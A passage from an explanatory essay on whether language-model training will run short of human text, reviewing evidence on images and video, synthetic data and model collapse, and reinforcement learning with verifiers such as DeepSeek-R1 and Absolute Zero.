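With the higher figure for video, all four sources would delay the shortage by 2.9 years. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video would not prevent a shortage, and their apparent arithmetic error does not change that conclusion.

### Whether other media improve a model's language

The table may overstate the value of non-text data, because a token from a photograph could teach a language model much less than a token of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite 2023 experiments in which Aghajanyan and colleagues trained models on text mixed evenly with other kinds of data, such as images, speech and code. Aghajanyan and colleagues' scaling law for a mixture of two media takes the average error of two models trained separately, subtracts a fixed amount for the benefit of learning the two together, and adds penalties for competition between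 them, which shrink as the model and the data grow. A small model can therefore do worse when trained on a mixture than on one medium, while a large enough model does better. To test this, they trained a 30-billion-parameter model on speech and text, and it outperformed models trained on either alone.

That result shows that training on one medium can improve a model's performance on another, but speech is language, so it is weak evidence that photographs or silent video would do the same. A test with an even mixture also does not show how much text the other medium could replace. To measure that, researchers would have to hold the text fixed, add more and more of the other medium, and work out how much extra text would have lowered the error on language by the same amount. Villalobos and colleagues called for scaling laws of this kind.

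Computer code has come closest to passing such a test. In their experiments on repeated text, Muennighoff's group also filled gaps in their training sets with code. Villalobos and colleagues report that repeating text and adding code could make up for losing up to 75 per cent of the text. But code is also written by people, much of it is already on the public web, and its comments and documentation are ordinary prose.

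### LeCun's argument from the senses

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2024 that text provides far less data than the senses. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, each carrying roughly ten bytes a second, so the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes. A language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, at two bytes each, is trained on 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about a fiftieth as much. LeCun concluded that AI will not reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.

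The comparison depends heavily on the unit. If each second of sight counts as 30 text tokens, as in the video estimate, the child has taken in about 1.7 billion tokens, nearly 6,000 times fewer than the model. The byte count includes every near-identical view of the same room, and converting to text tokens is a crude attempt to leave out that repetition. Children born blind learn to speak and reason without any of those 10¹⁵ bytes, though they still learn through touch and hearing.

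LeCun's argument is stronger as a point about growth, because people can produce video much faster than they can write. If all of the about 7 billion camera sensors made in 2020 recorded for a year, they would produce roughly a thousand times as much video as the web now holds. Most of it would show scenes where little happens, such as empty corridors and parked cars. Astronomy and genomics already produce data on this scale, equivalent at face value to about 10¹⁸ tokens, but Villalobos and colleagues could not say whether it would help a language model, because it is so repetitive and noisy.

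## Text written by models, 2023 to 2026

Images and video would delay the text shortage by three years at most, even if developers could use all of them. A language model, by contrast, can write as much text, called synthetic data, as its owner will pay for. The main objection to training on synthetic data is that it contains the model's mistakes and leaves out whatever the model failed to learn, so the next model trains on a worse sample than the last one did.

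### How a bell curve collapses

A bell curve is the simplest example of the problem. Suppose we fit one to the heights of 100 randomly chosen people, using their mean and variance (the average squared distance from the mean). We then discard those heights, draw 100 new ones from the curve, and fit another curve to them. Each curve is a new generation of the model.

A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the fitted curve is on average a little too narrow. With 100 samples, the expected variance shrinks by 1 per cent per generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, of the original. A few unusually wide sequences raise this average, so most end up narrower, with a median variance of about 13 per cent of the original.

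Dividing by 99 instead of 100 when calculating the variance corrects the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. But random errors still multiply from one generation to the next, and the median variance falls to about 36 per cent of its original value. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove that the variance eventually reaches zero even with this correction. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) find that this takes roughly as many generations as there are samples in each, so larger samples slow the collapse.

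Rare words disappear in a similar way. Suppose a bacterium's name appears once in a collection of a million words, and each generation of the model writes a million new words with the same frequencies as the previous collection. The next collection has a 37 per cent chance of omitting the name, and after that no later generation can recover it. For a word that occurs five times, the chance of omission is below 1 per cent. Suresh and colleagues show that the time a model takes to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text.

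Shumailov and colleagues first described this process in 2023 and named it "model collapse". A model first loses the rare cases (early collapse), and later its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data (late collapse). Sampling is the main cause, but errors also arise when a model is too simple to represent the data or when training doesn't find the best fit.

### The experiment with Wikipedia

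To test language models, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They then used this generated text, which was as large as the original collection, to train the next generation of the model.

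They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between. Training on real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Generations trained only on model-written text then got worse, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points" in the paper's wording, though they still predicted Wikipedia better than the original OPT-125m. When each generation also received a random tenth of the real data, performance fell only slightly.

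The text itself deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model continued with a list of black-tailed, white-tailed, blue-tailed and red-tailed jackrabbits.

The set-up made collapse more likely than it would be in commercial training. The model generated text by searching for highly probable continuations, which favours common phrases over rare ones, and nobody removed the bad passages. Each generation's text also replaced the previous data, whereas commercial developers have no reason to delete the human text they already hold.

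### Adding to the old data instead of replacing it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when developers keep the old data. They trained small language models, of 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of simple children's stories. Each generation of models then wrote a new collection of the same size. Error rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

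They also proved a result for a linear model, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of its inputs. Each generation adds random noise to the previous model's predictions and fits a new model to them. If E is the error of the first model, trained only on real data, then after n generations the error is

- nE, if each new set of data replaces the last;
- E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if the data accumulate.

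After 100 generations, replacement multiplies the error by 100, while accumulation multiplies it by only 1.63. With accumulation, the noise from generation n affects only one nth of the data, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/n². The sum of these 1/n² terms approaches π²/6, so the error can never exceed 1.645E.

This answers the fear that models will inevitably become useless, but it does not show that synthetic data can relieve a shortage. In the linear model, adding synthetic data never reduces the error below E and can raise it by up to about 64 per cent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also found that accumulation slowed but did not stop collapse in an image model, and minor details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

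In "Strong Model Collapse", Dohmatob and colleagues replied with a stricter standard, under which a model has collapsed if adding more training data no longer improves it, even if its error stays bounded. According to the summary by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues in "Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training" (2025), as little as 1 per cent synthetic data can cause collapse, and larger models may reduce the problem without eliminating it.

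To see how such a small share can matter, suppose 99 per cent of a set of height measurements are accurate and 1 per cent are 10 centimetres too high. Collecting more measurements in the same proportions reduces the random error, but the average will still be 0.1 centimetres too high. Gerstgrasser's result is compatible with this, because a bounded error need not approach zero.

Both sides proved their results for much simpler models than the ones developers train, and Dohmatob's language experiment used a model with only 124 million parameters. Whether a small lasting error matters also depends on what the synthetic text adds, which depends on how developers make it.

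### Rewriting web pages and generating textbooks

The most common method is rephrasing, in which a developer asks an existing model to rewrite a web page, perhaps in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. Software discards obviously faulty results, and the developer mixes the rest with ordinary web text to train a new model.

A generator might turn the case report sentence "The culture grew a gram-negative anaerobic rod, probably Bacteroides" into a question about which genus a physician should suspect, followed by the answer. It might also write a sentence that starts with *Bacteroides* and describes its shape and staining. That sentence could help with the reversal curse because it states the fact in the other direction.

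To generate a textbook, the developer gives the model only a topic or an outline, often drawn from keywords on web pages. The model then writes chapters with explanations, examples and exercises. The facts come from what the model learned in training, so there is no source page to check them against.

Kang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared these methods by training over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. At the larger data budgets, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached a given error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained only on web text. Training only on rephrased text was no better than training only on web text, and training only on model-written textbooks was notably worse.

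These results partly contradict the stricter version of the model collapse theory. Kang and colleagues saw no deterioration from rephrased text, and their fitted formulas predicted a lower final error for almost every mixture than for web text alone. The results for textbook-style text were closer to the theory's predictions. But the experiment covered only one generation of synthetic data, so it cannot show what happens when each new model learns from the previous model's output.

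The 5-to-10-fold figure also depends on a weak baseline, unfiltered Common Crawl. Rewriting that text removes some of the clutter that developers already filter out. The 2028 forecast counts only text good enough to train on, so one cannot simply add the 1.8 to 2.6 years that a 5-to-10-fold gain would imply.

### Prompts, generators and source pages

Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, made a stricter comparison. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens and compared the results with DCLM, a carefully filtered web collection. They trained most of their models, each with 1.2 billion parameters, on 21 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 12 tests.

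The prompt used to rewrite the pages mattered most. Pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia scored 13.14, below DCLM's 13.77. Four formats with more structure did better, especially when half the training text was ordinary web text.

| Format | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web text |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical word problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
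| Lists of common questions | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

Larger generators were seldom worth the extra compute. With the word-problem prompt, the score was 13.80 for a generator with 270 million parameters, 15.31 for one with a billion, and 14.76 for one with 27 billion. Kang and colleagues similarly found that data from a 70-billion-parameter generator was no better than data from an 8-billion-parameter one.

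Varied text was more useful for training than text that followed instructions more closely. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 word-problem samples from Qwen 3, an Alibaba model. All of them followed the instructions, but 115 began with identical text. SmolLM2, a Hugging Face model, gave complete solutions in only 68 per cent of its samples, but its most common opening appeared three times. Across the four formats, models trained on SmolLM2's text averaged 16.55, compared with 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's. Some of SmolLM2's advantage may come from its earlier training on rewriting tasks.

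The studies disagree about how much synthetic text to use. Kang and colleagues found the lowest error at about 30 per cent, while Niklaus and colleagues got their best test scores at 60 to 80 per cent. Much of the gap is probably due to their different measures. Error on human writing depends on how well a model predicts all the ways people express themselves, while training on clearly formatted facts helps it answer many test questions. Niklaus and colleagues warn against mistaking text that merely resembles the tests for better general training data.

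Rewriting might also recover pages that developers now throw away. A model trained half on high-quality pages and half on rewritten low-quality ones scored 12.99, compared with 11.82 for one trained on high-quality pages alone. A model trained with rewritten high-quality pages scored 14.30, so part of the gain came from the tutorial format rather than from the extra pages. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that only 10 to 40 per cent of web text was usable. If rewriting made all the rest equally useful, the stock would be 2.5 to 10 times as large, and the shortage would come 1 to 2.6 years later. These figures are upper limits, since much of the rejected text has little worth rewriting.

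Cost is no longer a serious obstacle to generating text with models. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to produce the 486-billion-token FinePhrase dataset in about 14,700 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. At that rate, about 1,000 H100s could generate 300 trillion tokens in a year, as much as the effective stock of human text. Paying people to write a comparable amount would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year for several years.

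### What a model can and cannot add

A model that learns about the world only from text cannot create new information about the world by writing more. Information theory states this as an inequality. Let W be the facts about the world, X the text that the generator trained on, and Y the text it writes. If Y depends on W only through X, then

I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X),

where I measures how much knowing one thing tells you about another. No amount of rewriting can make Y tell a reader more about W than X does.

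Suppose a hospital laboratory discovers that a strain of *Bacteroides* has become resistant to a drug, and nobody publishes the result. A model could write a million pages about *Bacteroides* without including this fact. It might guess correctly, but a reader could not tell from its pages which guess was right. The same limit applies to the institutional and experimental knowledge that *The Curious Language Model* says documents do not contain.

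Large gains are still possible under the inequality, because it does not limit how easily another model can learn from Y. A model may need thousands of examples to learn a fact, and rephrasing can supply them from a single document. A generator can also combine facts from separate documents, such as a symptom described in one and its treatment in another. It can also work out consequences, such as a theorem from a set of axioms. The axioms already imply the theorem, but a student who has read only the axioms may be far from finding it.

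A generator can pass on more than its source pages contain if it has trained on other text. This complicates small experiments, in which the generator has usually trained on far more text than the model that learns from it. The leading developers have no such generator for their own models. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit from larger generators, which is encouraging for these developers because a transfer of knowledge should have favoured generators with more knowledge.

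Selecting which model-written text to keep can also add outside information. If people or a program reject wrong answers, the remaining text contains information from that checking as well as from the generator. This works particularly well when a verifier, such as a proof checker, can determine which answers are right.

### Building questions from several documents

Mathematics shows how far combination and derivation can stretch a limited collection. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe SynthLLM, which turns web pages into mathematical questions. They began with about 520,000 pages and wrote questions in three ways:

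1. A model extracts questions already on a page and writes a few similar ones.
2. The model lists the page's topics and concepts, picks a random combination, and writes a question that uses them.
3. Software links concepts that appear on the same page, builds a network of about 32,000 topics and 200,000 concepts, and follows random links to choose a combination. It then finds the two pages that best match, and the model writes a question from both.

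A separate 72-billion-parameter model wrote the answers. The full collection had 7.4 million questions and answers, or 4.5 billion tokens. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on it solved 71.3 per cent of the problems in the MATH test, compared with 67.5 per cent for a model of the same size trained on 14 million examples from another synthetic collection.

Qin and colleagues also generated up to 150 questions per page from only 2,000 pages. At 150, results were still improving when the questions recombined concepts but had levelled off when they rephrased existing questions, so recombination gets more out of the same pages.

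They fitted a formula to the MATH results and predicted that gains would diminish after about 300 billion tokens. This prediction is very uncertain because 300 billion tokens is 67 times more data than they tested. The study also concerned post-training, so the models had already learned from vast amounts of human text. Nobody checked the larger model's answers, so the smaller model could learn its errors as well as its methods.

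### Training the generator on what helps the learner

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) tried to get more from a small collection without adding outside facts. Their method, SynPro, alternates between training the main model and training the generator:

1. The main model trains on human text, along with rephrased and restructured versions of it, until it stops improving on a separate reference set.
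2. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator to earn higher scores for well-written text, faithfulness to the source, and usefulness to the main model.
3. The adjusted generator rewrites the same human text again, and the new versions join the old ones for the next round.

Yu and Xiong estimate how useful a passage is by measuring the main model's error on it, training the model briefly on the reference set, and measuring the error again. A large drop suggests that the passage contains something the model needs for the reference tasks but has not yet learned.

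They gave each model only a tenth of the text recommended for its size. If demand kept growing 2.4-fold a year, developers would face the same shortfall about 2.6 years after text first ran out. A 2-billion-parameter model trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 54.5 per cent on nine tests. SynPro raised this to 58.6 per cent, slightly above the 57.8 per cent of a model trained on 70 billion different tokens of human text. Across three model sizes, SynPro was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much text as plain repetition.

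The faithfulness score made a considerable difference. An automatic judge rated 96.1 per cent of SynPro's restructured passages faithful to the source, compared with 34.8 per cent before the generator was trained. In the smallest model, SynPro closed 79 per cent of the gap between repeated and fresh text. It closed only 39 per cent without the faithfulness score, and 57 per cent when synthetic text from earlier rounds was discarded. The latter result fits Gerstgrasser's finding that accumulating data works better than replacing it.

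If the gain held for the largest models, it would delay the shortage by 1.4 to 1.9 years. The gain might not add fully to those from better training on repeated text, because Yu and Xiong compared SynPro with plain repetition and other ways of selecting or rewriting data, not with ensembles. The generator also relied on some outside information. Its earlier training covered much more text, and the reference set consisted of worked language tasks, which may have steered it towards material that suits test questions.

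### Whether synthetic text can replace human text

Developers already use synthetic pretraining data on a large scale. Niklaus and colleagues report that researchers rephrased two trillion tokens for Nemotron-CC, Nvidia's open training collection. They also cite technical reports for several recent models trained on hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. According to Kang and colleagues, Phi-4's developers argue that textbook-style data particularly improves reasoning in large training runs, where more web text brings diminishing returns, but acknowledge that it can weaken a model's factual knowledge and make it hallucinate more.

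These reports show that developers find synthetic text useful, but not that it can make up for missing human text. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds no definitive evidence that synthetic data can fully offset the loss of real data in pretraining.

SynPro is the closest to a counterexample, since on average it beat a much larger collection of fresh human text. But on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for an everyday description, SynPro's 2-billion-parameter model scored 53.9 per cent, while the model trained on fresh text scored 56.5. SynPro also trailed on PIQA, a test of practical knowledge about physical objects. Niklaus and colleagues found that their synthetic formats lagged behind web text on the same two tests, and that mixing in web text helped. Both studies suggest that rewriting improves a model's factual knowledge more than its sense of how everyday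 situations unfold, which people seldom state as facts.

Stanford HAI's conclusion still holds for the largest models, because no study has compared synthetic text with an equal amount of fresh human text at that scale. It now needs qualifying for small models, because synthetic text that stays close to human sources can match fresh text on many tests. The best results still come from training on both kinds of text.

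### Machine-written pages on the web

Developers choose to generate synthetic data and can record its source, but they have less control over the machine-written pages that other people publish. Graphite, a search-marketing company, estimated in 2025 that about half of new English-language articles on the web were machine-written. Such estimates rely on software that can mistake human writing for machine writing and vice versa, so they may be too high or too low.

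Text written by models has little effect on the amount of human text. The 2028 forecast depends mostly on text that already exists, and the stock grows about 7 per cent a year. If half of that growth were machine-written and worthless for training, the stock would reach 344 trillion tokens in 2028 instead of 393 trillion, and the shortage would come less than two months earlier.

Loss of quality is a greater concern, especially for recent subjects. Old web archives preserve human writing about earlier events, and Gerstgrasser's results suggest that keeping them prevents the worst forms of collapse. But they contain nothing about a drug approved last year, so a developer has to use recent pages, some of which may repeat a model's mistakes about the drug without any label showing that a model was the source.

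Shumailov and colleagues therefore expect companies that collected web text before language models became popular to have an advantage. They suggest that developers share information about which text their models produced, but they don't know how anyone could track such text on a large scale. Buyers already have a reason to pay for text they know people wrote, so ISBNdb advertised old books as free of machine-written text.

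## Learning from checked attempts, 2024 to 2026

In reinforcement learning with a verifier, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a separate program checks which are right, and training makes the correct ones more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution, and the model can keep attempting the same problem for as long as the developer pays for compute.

A verifier might compare a number with an answer key, run software tests, or check each line of a formal proof. META-DENDRAL used recorded spectra for the same purpose in the 1970s.

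### One group of sixteen attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by DeepSeek on its reasoning models, describes a method called group relative policy optimization. Suppose the model is asked how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly, and the answer key lists 24. The model writes 16 attempts, each with its reasoning and a final answer. Four of them reach 24 and get a reward of 1, while the other twelve get 0.

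The training program then works out each attempt's advantage, which is how far its reward r lies above or below the group's average:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the four correct attempts and lowers the probability of those in the other twelve. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 had succeeded or all 16 had failed, every attempt would have scored the average and the model would have learned nothing from the group.

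Every token in an attempt shares the same advantage. When a correct attempt contains a mistake that the model later fixed, training reinforces the mistake too. Over many groups, useful steps appear more often in successes than in failures, and the effects of other steps tend to cancel out. The method also limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

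### Self-play and generated theorems

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go without studying any human games. It received only the rules and played against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. The rules determined who won, so no person had to judge the play. AlphaZero beat the strongest existing programs in all three games.

Mathematics has no opponent to supply problems, so they have to come from another source. For AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, DeepMind's software drew random diagrams, deduced everything it could about them, and traced each conclusion back to the steps that led to it. This produced about 100 million theorems with proofs. A language model trained on them learned to suggest extra points and lines, and a deduction program completed the proofs. The system solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past International Mathematical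 Olympiads. AlphaGeometry did not use reinforcement learning, but it showed that valid proofs derived by a program could replace human-written proofs as training data. Like AlphaZero, it worked in a field whose rules programmers could write down completely.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied trial and error to a general language model. It started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pretrained, and skipped the usual next stage of imitating worked solutions because its researchers suspected that human patterns of reasoning would restrict what the model tried. They rewarded the model only for a correct final answer and for following a required layout that separated the reasoning from the answer. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

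The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, raised its average accuracy on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Combining the answers from several attempts raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. The competition has only 30 problems, but a gain of 62 points is too large to be luck. During training the model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of either. The training used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75 per cent of the compute spent on pretraining, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

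R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To build the more polished DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek also used a verifier as a filter. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of thousands of problems, and software kept the readable ones with the right answer. People and another model then tidied the wording, and DeepSeek used the results as ordinary training text. A later round of filtering, called rejection sampling, contributed to a collection of about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

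Reinforcement learning also learns from failures, which filtering discards. But developers can reuse filtered solutions to train other models, as DeepSeek did to improve several smaller ones. The extra stages in training the final DeepSeek-R1, with their human editing, mostly made it more pleasant to use than R1-Zero. It scored 79.8 per cent on AIME 2024, hardly more than R1-Zero, but 87.6 against R1-Zero's 24.7 on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model answers general requests.

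### Problems that a model sets itself

R1-Zero wrote its own solutions, but DeepSeek still supplied the questions. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model set programming puzzles and solve them. Each puzzle involves a program, an input and the program's output. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write the program from example inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter runs the code to produce the correct answer when the model sets a puzzle, and to check the model's answer when it solves one.

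The model earns a reward for setting puzzles of suitable difficulty. If it solves a puzzle in a fraction s of its attempts, it earns 1 − s for setting that puzzle, but it earns nothing if it always or never solves it. For a puzzle it solves in one of eight attempts, the reward is 0.875. Zhao and colleagues started the process with one trivial program, which returns its input, and report that the model could have started without it.

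A 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, already specialized in code, improved its average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 problems that people had selected, scored 48.6. On mathematics alone, the self-taught model improved from 23.9 to 39.1, even though its training contained only code, but models trained on selected mathematics problems scored as high as 45.8.

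The benefit varied widely with the starting model. Qwen coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2. The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers to the puzzles, although all these models had already trained on enormous amounts of human text and code.

### How gains grow with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring what additional reinforcement learning achieves. They found that a model's success rate R on new problems follows an S-shaped curve:

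R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used, M is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, using ten times M gives 91 per cent of the possible gain, and using a hundred times M gives 99 per cent.

In their largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the next 50,000. More compute meant more passes over the same collection of about 52,000 mathematics problems, so the model kept improving without new ones. But even with the best training recipe, no amount of compute would take that model past 61 per cent on problems of this kind. This ceiling depends partly on engineering. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent, and a larger model had a higher ceiling.

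Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied the question in two computer games. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, they predicted results at up to a hundred times the compute of their smaller experiments and set a record of 54.0 per cent on Craftax, a survival game. They also found that the best model size in Craftax temporarily shrank as compute grew. Because of such irregularities, they doubt that every environment has a scaling law. The networks they trained were small and processed images, so the numbers do not carry over to language models, but the doubt about scaling laws may still apply.

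The most pessimistic estimate comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used published scores for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare two ways of using more compute, which were doing more reinforcement learning and letting the trained model write longer answers. Training took about 10,000 times more compute to produce the same gain as 100 times more compute for answers. In *How well does RL scale*, a version of the essay posted on a forum, he guesses that an improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times more reinforcement learning.

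Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data behind these ratios are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast. Both objections are fair, but Ord's point about the low starting level does not depend on the exact ratios. DeepSeek could have spent 27 times as much on R1-Zero's reinforcement learning before matching the cost of pretraining. Beyond that, each tenfold increase would cost more than building the original model did.

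### The argument for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Rich Sutton argued for this route in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They said that developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data that can still improve a strong model, and that new theorems and scientific discoveries are not in that data. A system that learns by acting produces its own data, which gets better as the system does. Their example was AlphaProof, another DeepMind program, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

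Silver and Sutton also wanted rewards to come from measured results, such as a patient's heart rate or a student's exam marks, rather than from a person's opinion of the proposed action. They argued that a system that has to please human judges cannot discover plans that the judges don't appreciate.

*DeepSeek-R1* also argues that solutions written by people often leave out the checking and rethinking that led to them, so a model that imitates the solutions has no examples of those steps to learn from. With a verifier, an expert only has to recognize a right answer, and the model finds its own way of reaching it. This avoids the hardest part of the knowledge engineers' work in the 1980s, which was getting experts to explain how they think.

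### At most one bit per attempt

A verifier's right-or-wrong mark gives the model very little information. The information in each mark is the entropy of the model's success rate, the measure Quinlan used to choose questions for ID3. It reaches its maximum of 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time. When success is rare, a failure is expected and so gives little information. The last column below gives the share of 16-attempt groups from which the model would learn nothing because every attempt received the same mark.

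| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Groups with no difference between attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.00 | 0.003 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 0.47 | 19 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 0.08 | 85 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 0.01 | 98 per cent |

Ord compares learning from checked attempts with pretraining in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He estimates that for most of pretraining, a model can learn about 3 bits from each token of human text. A reasoning attempt may take more than 10,000 tokens and teach the model a single bit, or roughly 0.0001 bits per token. A long software task may take a million tokens, which makes the figure a hundred times lower. Ord expects models trained this way to become very good at what they practise without gaining the breadth that pretraining gave them.

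He acknowledges that the comparison may mislead, because bits differ in value. Whether an answer was right always matters to the task, while much of the information in web text concerns things like the exact wording of a hasty comment. Partial credit could also provide more than one bit per attempt. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts yielded at most 5.3 million bits of right-or-wrong marks, or about 670 kilobytes. At 3 bits per token, its pretraining text offered about 8 million times as many bits, but those marks were enough to raise the model's AIME score fivefold.

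*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A worked solution does not show which of its features matter, so a model that imitates it has to absorb them all. Rewards separate useful features from accidental ones, because only the useful ones keep appearing in successful attempts. To test this, the researchers froze a Qwen model with about 7 billion parameters and trained 13 added numbers, 26 bytes in all. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 76 to 91 per cent. Training the same 13 numbers by imitation raised it only to 83 per cent. On six sets of mathematics problems, most of them harder, training 196 numbers gave 87 per cent of the improvement from training the whole model.

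This answers the worry about efficiency well, but 26 bytes cannot hold much mathematics, so the Qwen model must already have contained nearly all the knowledge it needed. Morris and colleagues suspect that its pretraining data included similar problems.

Reinforcement learning is a poor substitute for text that records facts that just happen to be true. Identifying one bacterium among 8,192 candidates takes 13 bits of information, so a model with no prior knowledge would need at least 13 right-or-wrong marks, and about 4,000 on average if it could only guess one name at a time. A textbook can give the name in one sentence.

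### Whether training adds abilities or sharpens old ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at using what it learned in pretraining, a shortage of text still limits what the model can do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems when k was small. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, an original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts.

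An example with two problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the original model solves the first in 20 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. Its average for a single attempt rises from 11 to 45 per cent. With 128 attempts at each problem, though, the original model almost always solves the first and solves the second 92 per cent of the time, for an average of 96 per cent, while the trained model averages only 50 per cent.

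A model can reach the correct number by luck despite bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models had solved. The original model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one valid line of reasoning. They also found that training a small model on a stronger model's solutions did extend what it could solve, which suggests that the limit comes from the method of learning from checked attempts.

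Several papers support them. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's success on single attempts by 2.1 points, but its pass@64 fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares models token by token and finds that training mostly promotes words to which the original model already gave a high probability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that training changes a model's final choice of words but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged.

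Liu and colleagues, cited in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), contend instead that long training on varied subjects widens the range of problems a model can solve. The paper interprets the crossovers as probability moving from some problems to others, not as a fixed limit. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) suggests that the order of training matters. Reinforcement learning only sharpened models that had first imitated solutions to the same questions, but when researchers applied it directly to a partly pretrained model, success improved at both 1 and 32 attempts.

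The companies with the strongest models of 2026 disclose little about how they train them, so the best evidence for new abilities comes from more open projects. *KARL* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train GLM 4.5 Air, a Chinese model, as an agent that works through a task in many steps. After three rounds, the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the original's best in 16. It also began to solve tasks it had always failed before. This is a large improvement, but 16 attempts may be too few to show that the abilities are new. In *What Broke & Why*, the trained model was still ahead at 16 attempts and fell behind only at 64.

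On short mathematics problems, the evidence favours sharpening, but in long tasks the distinction matters less. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, it completes the task about once in 38,000 tries. If sharpening raises its accuracy on each step to 99 per cent, it completes the task 37 per cent of the time. The original model could do the task, but so rarely that nobody would be likely to see it succeed. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce abilities that are new in practice by making familiar steps more reliable, though it still needs pretraining to supply the steps.

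### Tasks without a reliable verifier

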